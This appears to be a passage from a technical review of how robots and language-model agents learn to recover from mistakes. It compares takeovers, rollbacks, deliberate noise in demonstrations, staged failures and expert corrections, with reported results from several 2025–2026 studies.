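When the robot always gets back, this simplifies to $1-(1-p)^k$, so the chance of never succeeding shrinks exponentially with $k$. The table uses $p=0.4$. In the last column, attempts are not independent. The robot always gets back, but it succeeds 80% of the time in half of the arrangements and never in the other half, so a single attempt still succeeds 40% of the time on average.

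| Attempts allowed | Always gets back | Gets back 90% of the time | Gets back half the time | Half of the arrangements are hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 62% | 52% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 73% | 56% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 83% | 57% | 50% |

The effect is larger in a task with several stages. A robot that completes each of five stages 80% of the time finishes the task in 33% of runs. If it can reliably go back after a failure and make one more independent attempt at each stage, each stage succeeds 96% of the time and the whole task 82% of the time.

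Real failures tend to repeat, however. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, ran the pretrained robot model $\pi_{0.5}$ several times from each starting arrangement in four simulated tasks. On a task with a hammer and a block, it succeeded in 54.0% of runs overall, but in only 43.2% of reruns after a failure. On the other three tasks, the rate fell from 60.8% to 43.3%, from 38.3% to 20.8% and from 34.0% to 21.5%. These reruns began with every object back in place, so a retry in a disturbed scene could do even worse.

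*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger version of this pattern. Four robot policies each tried again from states in which they had gone wrong. They succeeded in 15% to 20% of these attempts, while the best other policy for each set of states succeeded in 58% to 70%. The states all came from failed runs, which makes the original policy look somewhat worse than it is. Still, the gap suggests that many failures come from something the policy does consistently, in which case another attempt is likely to fail the same way. This is a good reason to follow a return with a demonstration of the right action, as the first rule of *RaC* requires, instead of relying on repetition alone.

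### Shirts, lids and takeaway boxes

Hu and colleagues tested their method with two robot arms on three real tasks: putting a child's shirt on a hanger and the hanger on a rack, sealing a container by snapping down four tabs, and packing a burger into a takeaway box with a spatula. They also tested it on a fourth task, assembling blocks, in simulation. Training began with a round of full demonstrations. People then helped the latest policy for six rounds on the shirt, ten on the container and nine on the box. The policy learned to copy the people's actions and any of its own runs that completed the whole task without help.

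With 5 hours of data, the robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier project, ALOHA Unleashed, had reached 75.0% on a very similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate at about 89 hours. Another, Seed GR-3, reached roughly 64% with 116 hours. The new robot had similar success to ALOHA Unleashed with about an eighteenth of the data, although the robots and models also differed. With 60 trials, the 78.3% is compatible with a true rate from 66% to 87%, so the result doesn't show that the new robot hangs shirts better than ALOHA Unleashed.

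The comparisons within the study are fairer. On the shirt task, *RaC* needed at most half as much data as full demonstrations to reach the same performance. For the other real tasks, collecting enough full demonstrations would have cost too much, so the main comparison was with HG-DAgger, in which people took over without either rule. *RaC* did consistently better than HG-DAgger, which in turn did better than full demonstrations for the same amount of human data. Corrections were therefore useful even when people mostly continued the task instead of going back.

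HG-DAgger differs from *RaC* in both rules, so its lower success can't be attributed to missing recoveries alone. On the simulated task, Hu and colleagues separately tested the second rule, ending the run after the takeover, with operators who were free to continue the task without recovering first. Ending the run gave better results for the same amount of data than letting the robot continue. Part of *RaC*'s lead over HG-DAgger therefore probably comes from stopping early.

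The trained robots used the recoveries they had learned. Across rounds of training, policies that made more recoveries in their successful runs also had higher success rates, and their successful runs took longer than those of the other methods. Hu and colleagues see this as evidence that acting for longer raises the success rate. But later rounds also had more data of every kind, which could raise both the number of recoveries and the success rate. Preventing the same policy from going back, or limiting how often it can, would test whether the recoveries themselves help. Longer runs can also be a disadvantage, as in *FailPoint-X*, where robots that had copied slow recoveries succeeded much less often under a strict time limit.

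### Being put back, or learning to go back

Other experiments seem to disagree about how much going back helps. *CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into short stages such as grasping and placing. At critical moments, a program measures the positions of the gripper and object, then makes the robot carry on, adjust its movement or repeat the stage. The researchers also trained the robot on short corrective demonstrations. To make these, they recorded failures in 100 runs, measured how far off the gripper or the object was, and generated new failure states with similar errors. Each demonstration ended once the current stage was back on course, such as when the robot had a firm grip again.

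For comparison, Xiao and colleagues tested a robot trained on additional ordinary demonstrations instead of corrections. When the same program detected trouble, they restored the state at the end of the previous stage and let the robot continue as usual. Average success over three simulated tasks was 39.7% without help, 45.7% with this rollback and 64.0% with the full method. They conclude that going back can remove accumulated error but doesn't teach the robot what to do in a failed state.

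In *RoboRecover*, going back did slightly better than a learned correction. Li and colleagues tested $\pi_{0.5}$ on 200 simulated failure states, five times each. It succeeded in 64.4% of attempts when it started from the failure state and 74.0% when the simulator started it 30 steps earlier. Success was 71.2% when a separate controller acted for the first 30 steps from the failure state and then handed back to $\pi_{0.5}$. This controller had learned from other policies that succeeded where $\pi_{0.5}$ usually failed. When a program decided when to step in, success rates were 77.0% for going back and 75.5% for the correction. The differences between going back and the correction are small enough that they could easily be chance.

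Sheng and colleagues also compared a learned correction with a scripted retreat, which moves the arm back to its position 120 steps earlier and leaves the objects where they are. Both clearly helped on the hammer task, with no detectable difference between them. Neither had a detectable effect on the other three tasks.

| Experiment | What goes back | Gain from going back | Gain from learned correction |
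|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, three tasks | The robot, to the end of the previous stage | 6.0 points | 24.3 points, with corrective instructions |
| Li and colleagues, 200 failure states | The whole scene, by 30 steps | 9.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Sheng and colleagues, hammer task | The arm only | 14.9 points | 13.5 points |

The last column mixes very different kinds of correction. Sheng and colleagues tested a controller that received only the robot's joint angles, so it couldn't react to where the objects were. Some of the rescues it learned from were retreats. The large gain in the top row comes from corrective training and corrective instructions together. In a separate test on five simulated tasks, Xiao and colleagues found success rates of 31.6% with neither, 35.8% with the instructions alone, 40.8% with the training alone and 54.8% with both. The rollback robot had no corrective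 training, so its low score doesn't show how useful going back would be to a robot with that training.

None of these tests of going back contradicts *RaC*, because in all of them a simulator or script, rather than the learner, returned the robot to an earlier state, and the same policy tried again. *Rewind-IL* (2026) uses this method as a safeguard for deployed robots. When it detects a failure, it returns the robot to an earlier state that it has checked and restarts the policy. Because the policy gets no further training, the robot continues to depend on the safeguard. In *RaC*, a person performs the return while the recorder runs, and the robot learns to do it alone, with the objects still where the failed attempt left them. The robot also learns from the demonstration that follows.

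A direct test of the recovery segment would vary only whether each takeover starts with a return, while keeping the second rule and the operator's hours the same. The tests of rollback instead measure how often the existing policy would succeed on another attempt.

*EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that robots need to be taught recovery. The team trained a real robot on four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes and putting a brush into a cup, and tested it from both normal and failed starting arrangements. Each recovery demonstration started in a failed arrangement, corrected it and then continued with the ordinary task. People recorded some of these demonstrations with the robot and many more by filming their own hands from their own viewpoint. Each figure below is an average over 80 runs.

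| Training data | Success from the normal beginning | Success from a failed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary robot demonstrations | 37.5% | 0% |
| The same, plus 300 ordinary human videos | 45.0% | 0% |
| The same 50, plus 300 human recovery videos | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| The same 50, plus 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| The same 50, plus both kinds of recovery data | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Both kinds of recovery data, with the paper's training method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

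More ordinary examples did not improve recovery. Human recovery videos helped little without robot recoveries, because a hand's movements don't specify the gripper's commands. The paper's training method therefore uses the videos only to learn how large the remaining correction is and how it unfolds over time. It uses the robot recoveries to learn the direction of the correction and the contact with the object. A second output of the network estimates whether the robot needs to recover. When the researchers left the recovery signal on permanently, the success rate from the normal start fell from 80% to 70%.

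The videos are worth having because they are quick to record. People recorded about 517 human recoveries per hour, compared with 49 robot recoveries. For roughly the same collection time, 80 robot recoveries led to 60.0% success from failed arrangements, while 50 robot recoveries and 300 videos led to 85.0%. The test failures were of the same general kind as those in training, so Ge and colleagues don't claim that the robot can handle new kinds of failure.

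Recovery data also improved success from the normal beginning in *EgoRecovery*, whereas training on recoveries alone cut it by two thirds in *FailPoint-X*. This may be because *EgoRecovery* kept training its robots on ordinary demonstrations and used recovery examples that continued into normal execution. But the robot recoveries added 50 examples to the training data, and 50 more ordinary robot demonstrations might also have improved success from the normal beginning.

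### Starting before the mistake

A person who steps in before the mistake does not have to work out how to get back from it. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a system that shows the operator the robot's next movement as an overlay on the real workspace before the robot makes it. This preview is useful for robots that plan a short sequence of actions at a time, because they may carry out part of a bad sequence before its effects are visible. If the operator takes over, the system stores both the robot's planned movement and the person's movement from the same state, then trains the robot to prefer the person's. In the expense claim, the clerk would see "hotel: training" before the agent entered it, so the agent would learn to avoid the mistake but not to repair it.

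*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) starts the correction before the mistake, by returning the robot to an earlier point after the mistake has happened. When a program raises an alarm, the robot goes back along its path while a person puts the objects back in place. The person then demonstrates from there. To choose the return point, the program measures the distance between the run so far and the closest demonstration. It picks the latest step at which this distance was at most a fifth of its value at the alarm. For example, if the distance is 0.50 at the alarm, the robot returns to the last step at which it was 0.10 or less.

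On four real tasks, this raised success by an average of 25.9% over three rounds of tests. That was more than four times the gain from Sirius, an earlier method in which people watch throughout and correct the robot from where it is. The two methods differ in several ways, but when Yu and colleagues ran their own system without the rewinding, it improved noticeably less. Going back made the first round more work, since people had to control the robot for a larger share of the time. That share then fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius.

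The operators in *ARMADA* put both the arm and the objects back before correcting the robot, so the demonstrations showed the right action in familiar states but little of how to deal with a disturbed scene. This suits tasks where the robot can't recover from a mistake, but it is less suitable for a robot that will work alone, because nobody will be there to put the objects back.

### Actions that nobody can undo

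If the robot tips over a cup of marbles while trying to lift it, returning the arm to its earlier position doesn't put the marbles back in the cup. Yu and colleagues give this as their reason for having people restore the scene, and they note that existing automatic resets work only for simple, reversible actions such as picking up an object and putting it down.

Whether a failure is recoverable also depends on the help available. *RESCUE* (2026) tested many saved points along each of 66 failed runs of one robot model. In 14 runs, simply continuing from at least one saved point met the paper's standard for recovery. Adding a scripted recovery raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither option met the standard from any saved point. Programs that generate corrections face a similar limit. In *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a program can propose a better action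 in a failed state only if some successful run contains a state that looks similar and is about as far along.

Most of the evidence in favour of going back comes from mistakes that can be undone. Li and colleagues excluded irreversible damage when they collected failures from ordinary robot runs, and they kept only states from which their test policies succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. Their gain of 9.6 points is therefore not evidence about broken objects or submitted forms. When a mistake can't be undone, a demonstration of the right choice has to begin before it, and one that begins afterwards can at most teach the agent how to limit the damage. For example, once the expense claim has gone to the accounts department, the clerk can show the agent how to withdraw it but can no longer correct the form.

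A retreat can also do harm. Sheng and colleagues tested a scripted retreat, and on one task where it brought no benefit, the share of otherwise successful runs that failed was 12.6 percentage points higher with the retreat than with a plain rerun (uncertainty range about 1 to 24 points). They warn that a badly timed retreat could cause a collision on a real robot.

### When the same failure comes back

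Going back one step doesn't help if the cause lies further back. Xiao and colleagues include such "carry-over" errors in their test of recovery. In one case, the robot puts the first of two shoes down the wrong way round, then fails to place the second. Going back to just before the second shoe leaves the first one wrong. On the harder shoe failures, which include this case, a robot with corrective training succeeded only 7% of the time by itself and 9% with the program that signals when to adjust or repeat a stage.

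Sometimes the cause is what the robot can't perceive rather than an action it took. After several rounds of training, the remaining failures in *ARMADA* came mainly from misjudging how a mug was turned or how deep the gripper was in a cup. Yu and colleagues think more corrections can't fully solve this, because the robot doesn't perceive the difference it would have to react to. The drone that flew into trees outside its camera's view had the same problem.

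Suppose the agent handling the expense claim misread the rules at step 2 and wrote a note that conference hotels count as training. Restoring $s_5$ removes the wrong entry but keeps the note, so the agent will probably record the hotel under training again. The clerk has to either go back to step 2 or show the agent how to check the note against the rules and correct it.

Reruns can help find the right starting point. A program restores $s_5$, lets the agent continue alone several times and counts how often the error returns, then does the same from $s_2$. This takes computing time but little of the clerk's time. A few repetitions aren't enough, because an agent that gets the step right in 40% of independent attempts will still fail five times in a row about 8% of the time, but ten times in a row only 0.6% of the time. If the agent keeps failing from $s_5$ but often succeeds from $s_2$, the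 cause probably lies between the two, and the correction should start there. If it keeps failing from both, going back further won't help until somebody shows it the right action or gives it the information it lacks.

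## Can people show recovery without waiting for the agent to fail?

Takeovers and relabelling both require the agent to make a mistake on its own first. If an agent makes a certain mistake in one claim out of 200, a clerk has to watch about 600 claims for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At five minutes per claim, that is 50 hours for one correction. The mistake also has to be tolerable, because no demonstration can undo damage such as a broken glass. Several methods avoid the wait by pushing the expert off course during an ordinary demonstration or by creating the off-course state directly.

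### Noise in the expert's controls

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to every command the expert gives while performing the whole task. The robot carries out the noisy command and drifts, and the expert steers it back. The learner copies the expert's command without the noise, so it learns the correction but not the disturbance.

The noise should lead to states like those the learner will reach, so DART fits it to the learner's errors:

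1. The expert records some demonstrations, and the learner trains on them by behaviour cloning.
2. On demonstrations held back from training, a program compares the learner's action $\hat\pi(s_t)$ with the expert's action $\pi^*(s_t)$ and computes the average
$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1T\,\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}.$$
3. It rescales the result to $\Sigma=\dfrac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma$.
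4. The expert records more demonstrations with Gaussian noise of covariance $\Sigma$, and the learner trains on everything.

The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ describes how large the errors are in each direction, and its trace, $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)$, is the mean squared error per step. $\alpha$ is a guess at the finished learner's total squared error over a run, allowing for the learner usually erring more in its own runs than on an expert's recordings. Suppose the learner's errors are typically 3 mm sideways and 1 mm forwards. If $\alpha$ is three times the measured total, both variances triple, and the noise is typically 5.2 mm sideways and 1.7 mm forwards.

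When the expert chooses from a fixed list of actions, the software replaces the chosen action with a different one at random, as often as the agent disagrees with the expert. If the agent disagrees with the clerk on one entry in 20, the software would alter one in 20 of the clerk's entries while the clerk files a claim, and the clerk would have to notice and correct each change.

The theoretical argument for DART uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which measures how poorly one distribution predicts samples from another, to compare the learner's runs with the noisy demonstrations. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the learner's total losses on the two over $T$ steps differ by at most $T\sqrt{D/2}$. Without noise, $D$ is infinite because a deterministic expert never takes the learner's slightly different actions, but Gaussian noise makes it finite. Since the two losses can't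 differ by more than $T$ anyway, the bound is informative only if $D$ is below 2 for a whole run.

In simulations where programs served as the experts, DART matched DAgger on four walking and running tasks, while behaviour cloning fell short on two of them. On the hardest task, which used a humanoid with 17 controls, DART took a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran to collect data earned over 80% less than the expert. A real robot could therefore fall far less often with DART.

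In a further test, noise in random directions did about as well as fitted noise when its total size was right, but noise that was 100 times too weak or at least 10 times too strong could lead to much larger errors. For these tasks, fitting is mainly useful for finding the right size.

Four people with robotics experience then taught a real robot to push groceries aside and reach a bottle of mustard. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, followed by 30 more under each of three conditions. The robot succeeded in 49% of tests when the extra demonstrations had no noise, 79% when the noise had three times the estimated variance, and 72% when it had six times. Laskey and colleagues suspect that the stronger noise was too much for people, though the 7-point gap could easily be chance. The study had no takeover condition, so it doesn't show how adding noise compares with on-policy correction.

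### When fixed noise is enough

A very small disturbance can provide information that ordinary demonstrations lack. In the earlier example, $x_{t+1}=\pm1.1\,x_t+a_t$, ordinary demonstrations keep $x$ at 0 and never reveal the sign. If noise moves $x$ to 0.01, the expert's next command is −0.011 if the sign is positive or +0.011 if it is negative, so the learner can tell which sign is right.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved a general version of this. Their scheme is simpler than DART. The noise has a fixed size $\sigma$ and no preferred direction, the expert records all the data in one round, and some runs have no noise. The theorem assumes that the expert can stabilise the system and that the system, the expert's policy and the learner's policy all respond smoothly. If half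 the runs are noisy, then

$$E_{\text{run}}\;\le\;C\,\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\,E_{\text{data}}.$$

$E_{\text{data}}$ is the learner's squared error on the demonstrations, summed over a run. $E_{\text{run}}$ is the squared distance between the learner's own run and the expert's, capped at 1 per step. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $T$, and the smoothness of the task limits how large $\sigma$ can be. With ordinary demonstrations alone, the corresponding factor can grow exponentially with $T$.

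The learner's errors and the noise both enter the system through the action, which is why the noise needs no fitting. Close to the expert's path, a deviation $\delta_t$ develops as

$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(A_t+B_tK_t)\,\delta_t+B_t\,e_t,$$

where $A_t$ and $B_t$ describe how the system responds to the state and the action, $K_t$ describes how the expert responds to the state, and $e_t$ is any disturbance to the action. Since noise and learner error spread in the same way, the noise explores most widely in the directions where errors would grow fastest. The directions it hardly reaches are ones that errors hardly reach either.

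Another result shows why some runs should have no noise. Suppose $x_{t+1}=x_t+a_t$ and the expert always chooses $a_t=-x_t$. Without noise, the expert reaches the target, 0, in one step and stays there. With noise, each later state is just that step's random disturbance. If $x$ has many dimensions, this disturbance is almost never close to zero, so the noisy demonstrations surround the target without reaching it. A learner can fit them perfectly and still act wrongly at the target, where it should spend nearly all its time. A single run without noise would expose this error because it includes the target.

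Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme on two simulated running figures, one of them a humanoid, with trained networks as experts. One round of noisy data did better than five rounds of DAgger or DART on the humanoid and about as well on the other figure. The share of clean runs made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. Training gave very poor results when the labels were the noisy commands instead of the ones the expert intended.

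Stronger noise helped up to a point. For the humanoid, the researchers set the upper limit on noise at the level where falls reduced the recorded steps to 80% of the maximum. Falling that often does no harm in simulation, but it would with a real humanoid. The researchers also warn that equal noise in all directions may not suit delicate manipulation, and they leave open how much additional rounds of interaction would help.

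Some robots may not need noisy demonstrations. If the system settles down by itself, as it often does when a low-level controller tracks the commanded positions, a policy can carry out a short sequence of actions before observing again. Its error when it runs then stays proportional to its error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. Using action sequences failed badly on the first running figure, which has no such controller.

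### A program that learns to help

Random noise wastes some of the expert's effort on disturbances that hardly matter, such as turning a cube slightly while carrying it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Data Inoculation*, replaced the noise with a policy that learns during the session. A person steers a robot arm with a 3D mouse, giving a command $a_t$ ten times a second. The program sees the command and the camera images, and the robot carries out

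$$\tilde a_t=a_t+\alpha\,\Delta_t ,$$

where each component of $\Delta_t$ lies between −1 and 1. With $\alpha=0.1$, the program can shift each movement by at most 3 mm along any axis and 0.01 radians in rotation. It doesn't alter the commands that open and close the gripper. It keeps each perturbation for half a second, because people found faster changes hard to counter. If the person doesn't react at all, the arm can therefore drift about 15 mm along an axis before the perturbation changes.

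The program isn't trained to cause trouble. The reward is −1 at every step until the task succeeds, so a policy that maximises it finishes as fast as possible. A value function $Q$ learns how good each executed command is, and the program chooses $\Delta_t$ to maximise

$$Q(o_t,\;a_t+\alpha\Delta_t)-\lambda\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2,$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes and $\lambda$ discourages large perturbations. To learn $Q$, the system also has to predict the person's next command, and a model cloned from that person's recordings does this.

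Even so, a program designed to help makes mistakes. Early in a session, $Q$ has been trained on little data and overrates some bad commands. The program pushes the arm towards them, and the person has to push back. Li and colleagues expect the final policy to make similar mistakes if it learns from the same data with the same objective, because it will probably overrate similar commands.

This argument is strongest for offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded rewards to evaluate actions, and weaker for a cloned policy, which doesn't use $Q$. Li and colleagues didn't compare the perturbations with the mistakes that the finished policies made. The perturbations also shrank during a session. At first, people succeeded less often with the program than without it, but they caught up after about a quarter of the session and later did better. By then the program was giving them some help,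 and a cloned policy that copies only the person's commands runs without that help.

The three test tasks were pushing a USB-C cable through a hole barely wider than its plug, balancing two cubes on a third, and removing a key from a keyboard with a small tool. Three operators collected data in nine sessions for the cubes and five for each of the other tasks. The researchers trained separate policies on each session's data and tested each policy 20 times.

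| Task and training method | Ordinary demonstrations | Random noise | Data Inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable, cloning | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Cable, offline reinforcement learning | 35% | 56% | 67% |
| Cubes, cloning | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Cubes, offline reinforcement learning | 42% | 42% | 59% |
| Keyboard, cloning | 63% | 69% | 72% |
| Keyboard, offline reinforcement learning | 81% | 67% | 84% |

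Data Inoculation clearly beat ordinary demonstrations on the cable and the cubes, but on the keyboard the difference was within the variation between sessions. Its lead over random noise is less certain, because only the 17-point lead on the cubes with reinforcement learning is large compared with that variation. On the cable and cube tasks, the maximum size of the random noise was also half that of the learned perturbations, so part of the lead may come from size, which DART's experiments showed can matter a lot.

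Some evidence suggests that the learned perturbations were better placed. On the cube task, nearly all failures happen while the arm is placing and releasing the cubes, and people did most of their counter-steering against the learned perturbations in that phase. With random noise, they did much of it while the arm was moving away after the release, when little can go wrong.

Over whole sessions, operators succeeded slightly less often with the program than without it, for example in 54.4% of attempts compared with 57.7% on the cubes. They also made fewer attempts with the program, 189 compared with 260 for the cable. The planned amount of data was the same, so each attempt probably took longer.

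### Do only the first steps of a takeover count?

Li and colleagues argue that in an ordinary takeover, only the first few steps after the switch directly address the learner's mistake, and that the robot is then back in states typical of the expert. Under Data Inoculation, people correct small deviations throughout the task. The paper gives no measurements for the claim about takeovers and has no takeover condition.

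Only the first state in a takeover comes from the learner's actions alone, but an expert can need many steps to undo a mistake. When *RaC*'s operators had to go back before continuing, at least a third of the takeover data was recovery. A clerk can change one wrong account in a step or two, but removing an error that has spread to several documents takes much longer.

In experiments by Hu and colleagues, learners trained on HG-DAgger's takeovers did better than learners trained on full demonstrations, so the later steps of a takeover don't appear to cancel the benefit. But those experiments can't show which steps helped. To find out, researchers could train one learner on the start of each takeover and another on an equal number of actions from the rest.

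### Failures on purpose

People can also set up a failure themselves and then demonstrate how to recover. Hu and colleagues describe an earlier protocol in which operators deliberately recorded failures, recoveries and successes that looked alike. The protocol was meant to help a program learn from little data how promising each state is.

Their objection is that people may invent failures the learner would never produce. A clerk who has to make up mistakes might leave a field empty or mistype an amount, but may not think to put a hotel under training, because that mistake comes from the agent's own reasoning about conference hotels. The learner's mistakes also change as it trains, and failures staged in advance don't change with them. The argument is plausible, but Hu and colleagues didn't test it.

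However, a failure can be useful even if the learner didn't produce it. Ge and colleagues trained robots with recovery videos that show human hands, so the failures in them can't have come directly from a robot's run. The videos helped, but the robots met the same general kinds of failure in the tests, so the results don't show what happens when the person staging failures wrongly guesses which ones the robot will meet.

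*CARE*, by Xiao and colleagues, avoids guessing by measuring real failures first and then generating similar ones. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) instead restores a recorded failure state in its simulator, and a person steers the robot from there with a 3D mouse. The person knows the task but doesn't see the original successful actions. If a failure has several sensible solutions, people can record more than one.

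This approach still needs a failure, but nobody has to be watching when it happens. If the recorded runs come from the current learner, the starting states match its mistakes exactly. An accounts department could use this approach by saving copies of the form and the agent's history. With a physical robot, somebody has to rebuild the scene by hand.

### Recovery examples from old recordings

Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, created recovery examples without any new demonstrations. Their method, PARS, is for policies that plan a sequence of arm positions, here 20 steps at a time. In training, a program takes a state from an existing demonstration and adds small errors to the robot's joint and gripper readings, leaving the rest of the scene as it was. The learner then has to produce a plan whose last 10 steps match the demonstration, while the first 10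 are free. If $f(o)$ is the plan for the true observation $o$, $f(\tilde o)$ the plan for the altered one, and $a$ the demonstrated sequence, the loss is

$$\ell\big(f(o),a\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(f(\tilde o)_{11:20},\,a_{11:20}\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the mismatch between two sequences and $\lambda$ is the weight of the recovery examples.

Suppose a joint turns from 0.50 to 0.80 radians over the 20 steps of the demonstration. If the altered reading is 0.45, the planned movements have to add up to 0.35 instead of 0.30. The learner can make up the extra 0.05 radians in any way over ten steps. Ordinary noise augmentation also alters the readings, but it keeps all 20 demonstrated steps as the target, which leaves no room for a gradual return.

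Park and Lee tested six kinds of policy on 51 simulated manipulation tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task. PARS raised every policy's average success rate by 7 to 12 percentage points. The plain transformer policy's rate rose from 57.4% to 67.7%. Ordinary noise augmentation changed the averages by −3 to +3 points.

The researchers also looked at states the original policies had reached in their own runs, choosing those furthest from the demonstrations. After training with PARS, four of the six kinds of policy planned movements from these states back towards demonstrated positions. The other two, both based on diffusion models, still planned to move away, but less far than before.

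The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because Park and Lee used the best setting for each task and trained each policy only once. The averages also include some large losses. On a task of pushing several buttons, the transformer policy fell from 90% to 44%. All the tests were in simulation, and the policies received exact measurements instead of camera images.

PARS alters only what the robot senses about its own body. It can teach an arm to return to its path when it is slightly to one side, but not to pick up a cup that has fallen over, because no recording shows a fallen cup. Similarly, in the expense claim, old recordings of correct forms don't show anyone reopening a line to change its account.

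### Match, safety and time

| Method | How closely the states match the learner's | Safety while collecting data | The person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | First state exact, later ones partly the expert's | The learner acts alone until somebody steps in | Watching or being on call, then correcting |
| DART | Similar in average size and direction of error | Expert in control, with disturbances | Full demonstrations, with extra steering |
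| Fixed noise | Small deviations around the expert's path | Expert in control, but strong noise can cause falls | Full demonstrations, with extra steering |
| Data Inoculation | Probably similar, but not measured directly | Expert in control, with each shift limited | Full attention throughout |
| Staged failures | Depends on the person's guesses | The person chooses the failures | Setting up and recovering |
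| Restored failures | Exact, if they come from the current learner | Safe in a simulator or a copy of the software | Recovering only |
| PARS | Small errors in the robot's own position | No new runs | None beyond the original demonstrations |

None of these studies compares the methods using equal hours of human work. DART and fixed noise matched or beat DAgger in simulation, but those experts were programs, which noise can't tire or confuse. With people in control, both DART and Data Inoculation did better than ordinary demonstrations, but neither study included takeovers. Data Inoculation also needs a person to steer for the whole session, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is expensive.

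Noise is a poor way to cover the rare failures that make takeovers slow to collect. DART fits its noise to average errors, and a mistake that happens in one claim out of 200 hardly changes the average. A saved copy is more useful for these failures. Once the agent has made a mistake in any logged run, several clerks can each correct it from the same starting point without waiting for it to happen again.

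The people who set up the disturbances can keep the program from taking actions that nobody can undo. Data Inoculation doesn't disturb the gripper, so the program can't open it and drop what the arm is holding. Software that disturbs a clerk's work could likewise change accounts and amounts on a draft form but never press "submit".

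## What has been found for language-model agents?

Most experiments on language-model agents use a stronger language model as the expert. This makes takeovers easy to arrange, because a program can hand over a half-finished run at any step, thousands of times, without a person watching. The learners are small models, so their scores are useful for comparing training methods but are weak evidence about the strongest agents. Much of the work uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The agent has to find each bug and write a patch that passes the project's tests.

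### A stronger model finishes the run

Lauffer and colleagues call their takeovers on-policy expert corrections and collect them as follows:

1. A program picks a switch step at random between 0 and 30.
2. The learner works on a bug up to that step. If it finishes sooner, the program discards the run.
3. The expert takes over and works until it submits a patch or runs out of steps.
4. The program tests the patch and keeps the run only if every test passes.
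5. A filter removes runs that repeat an identical action three times in a row or read files 20 or more times in a row.
6. The learner trains on the expert's turns only.

In one of these runs, the learner spent 29 turns failing to find the bug. The expert then found it, wrote a patch and tested it. Letting the expert finish has a practical advantage over asking for one action, because tests can check a finished patch but not a single step.

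The same study measured how covariate shift grows during a run. The expert and two learners already trained to copy it, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, each produced 50 runs on a set of ten bugs. At each turn, another model converted the history so far into 4,096 numbers, and the researchers compared the average and spread of each learner's histories with the expert's. The distance between them dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. The distance between random samples of the expert's own runs stayed low. *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* reports that the two learners' curves were very similar. The larger model therefore drifted about as much as the smaller one. This measure also counts harmless differences, such as reading the same files in another order, so it doesn't show how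 much of the drift came from mistakes.

### The best results came from mixed data

In the larger experiment, the expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The 32B learner had already trained on 2,000 of the expert's runs. The table shows how many of the 500 problems the learner solved after training on more data.

| Further training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
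| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 takeover runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 takeover runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| Takeover data, without the filter for repetition | 36.4% |
| Takeover data, with the learner's own turns also in the loss | 31.8% |

The best mixture contained almost 3,000 runs, and the model trained on it solved 20 more problems than the model trained on 3,000 full runs. That difference is about 1.3 standard errors if the two results are independent. The model trained on the smaller mixture solved 23 more problems than the one trained on 2,000 full runs, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. In the 7B experiment, where a 32B open model was the expert, takeovers improved performance by 14% relative to full expert runs, and the best learner solved 20.8% of the problems. The results all point in the same direction, but none is decisive alone.

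The comparison uses equal numbers of runs but does not equalize the amount of expert work. The expert writes only the later part of a takeover run, so 961 takeover runs contain less expert text than 961 full runs would. However, only 62.3% of the attempts in the main collection passed the tests, so the expert's work on many others was wasted.

Early experiments by Lauffer and colleagues also suggested that the mixture beats takeovers alone. This fits the robot results in *FailPoint-X*, where training on recoveries alone worsened performance when tasks started from the normal beginning. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) uses a similar mixture for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The agent acts alone for some steps, then a version of the same agent with written guidance completes the task. The training data combine the successful completions with full expert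 runs.

### Copying the learner's own turns

When the 32B learner also trained on its own turns, its score fell from 40% to 31.8%, almost back to its starting score. This drop of 41 problems is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At 7B, including the learner's turns made no difference.

Each of these runs ended in a correct patch because the expert had rescued it, but the learner's turns could still contain poor work. The same pattern appeared when a language model classified the failures. It attributed 40.8% of the original learner's wrong patches to a failure to follow instructions. The share fell to 24.2% for the best mixture but rose to 47.0% when the loss included the learner's turns, apparently because copying those turns reinforced the learner's existing behavior.

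By contrast, robots in the experiments by Mandlekar and colleagues improved when they copied their own uncorrected steps. A person had watched those steps and chosen not to intervene. With the language-model agents, the switch came at a random step, so nobody had approved what the learner did before it.

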